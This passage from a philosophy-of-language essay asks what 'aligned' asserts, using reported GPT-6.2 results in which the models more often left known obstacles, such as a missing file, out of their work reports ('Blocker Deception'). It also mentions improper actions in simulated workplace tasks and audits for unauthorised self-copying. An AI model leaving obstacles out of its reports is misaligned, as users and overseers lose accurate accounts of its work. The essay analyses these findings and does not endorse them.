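Published test results can be mixed in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI released two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra for difficult projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes the same finding in his highlights from the models' safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). He notes that both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The system card has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

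Both findings can concern the same target. An office worker who gives the model a job wants it to stay out of files it shouldn't open, and she also wants it to tell her if a file was missing. So "The model is aligned with its users' interests" names a target, but she still can't tell from it which of these to expect. If "aligned" works like "healthy", failures to mention obstacles may be enough to make the sentence false. If it means aligned on the whole, or in the respects that matter for the conversation, the sentence may be true. It also matters which product she uses, because extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

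Neither result shows that a model is aligned. "Fewer improper actions" compares the new models with an older one, and a model can improve on its predecessor without being aligned by anyone's standard, just as a child can be taller than her sister without being tall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had made a similar comparison in September, describing GPT-6 Astra as "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol". It went on to name some respects in which GPT-6 Astra was better aligned, such as keeping within the scope of what it is authorised to do, and reported that it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Readers could therefore work out what the comparison was about. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra "seemed pretty misaligned to me", which is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since the better aligned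 of two models may still be badly aligned.

Suppose a spokesperson summarizes the GPT-6.2 findings as "It is aligned" in an announcement read by engineers, customers and regulators. A mixed readership is normal for this subject. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* lists researchers, AI developers, policymakers and the general public as the intended readers of its earlier findings.

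An engineer deciding which files the model may open will probably take "aligned" to mean that it stays within its permissions. The workplace results support this, at least compared with the older model. A customer who relies on the model's own reports of finished work will take it to mean that the reports can be trusted, and the two tests with missing obstacles count against that. A regulator may mean something else. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but doesn't distinguish between conceptions of alignment when it discusses auditing. One audit might look for bias against some group of people, and another for the model's ability to copy itself without permission. Neither of the two GPT-6.2 findings shows whether the model has either problem.

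Priya spoke twice, so each remark could have its own completion. The announcement is a single utterance with three groups of readers, which is a problem for several accounts. An indexicalist has to find one value for the slot or say that the announcement has a different context for each reader. The driver who came for Jill could manage without a settled value, but he had only one decision to make. Here the engineer is choosing permissions and the customer is deciding whether to check the model's work. A completion that suits the engineer may lead the customer to trust a report that doesn't mention a missing file.

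For Bach, it depends on what the spokesperson means. If she means that the model stays within its permissions, the customer has misunderstood her. If she has no completion in mind and only wants to sound reassuring, she hasn't asserted anything, although many readers will believe she has. Recanati's account easily explains how the misunderstanding arises, since people in different jobs will find different interpretations most accessible. It doesn't so easily determine what the spokesperson said, because the Availability Principle relies on ordinary intuitions, and the engineer's intuitions conflict with the customer's. Travis has a similar difficulty if reasonable engineers and customers would understand the announcement differently.

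Minimalists have less trouble with a mixed readership, because the thin proposition is the same for everyone. For Borg it is true, since the models are surely aligned with something, but the three readers learn nothing useful from it. Cappelen and Lepore can add that the spokesperson also asserts the engineer's claim and the customer's claim. If the reports can't be trusted, she has then used the same sentence to tell the customer something false and the engineer something that may be true.

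The spokesperson can also make excuses afterwards more easily than Priya can. The customer had asked Priya about her staff, so Priya could hardly claim that she was only talking about the developer's instructions. Nobody asked the spokesperson anything, so when the customer complains about the missing file, the spokesperson can reply that she meant improper actions, and nothing in the announcement contradicts her. A critic, conversely, can wait to see what goes wrong and then choose a target that the model has missed, which is what worried Großmann. On Borg's account, the spokesperson is strictly liable only for the trivial truth, whether she or the critic wins the argument. An indexicalist would hold her to a completed claim, but a regulator would have to establish which claim it was before enforcing it.
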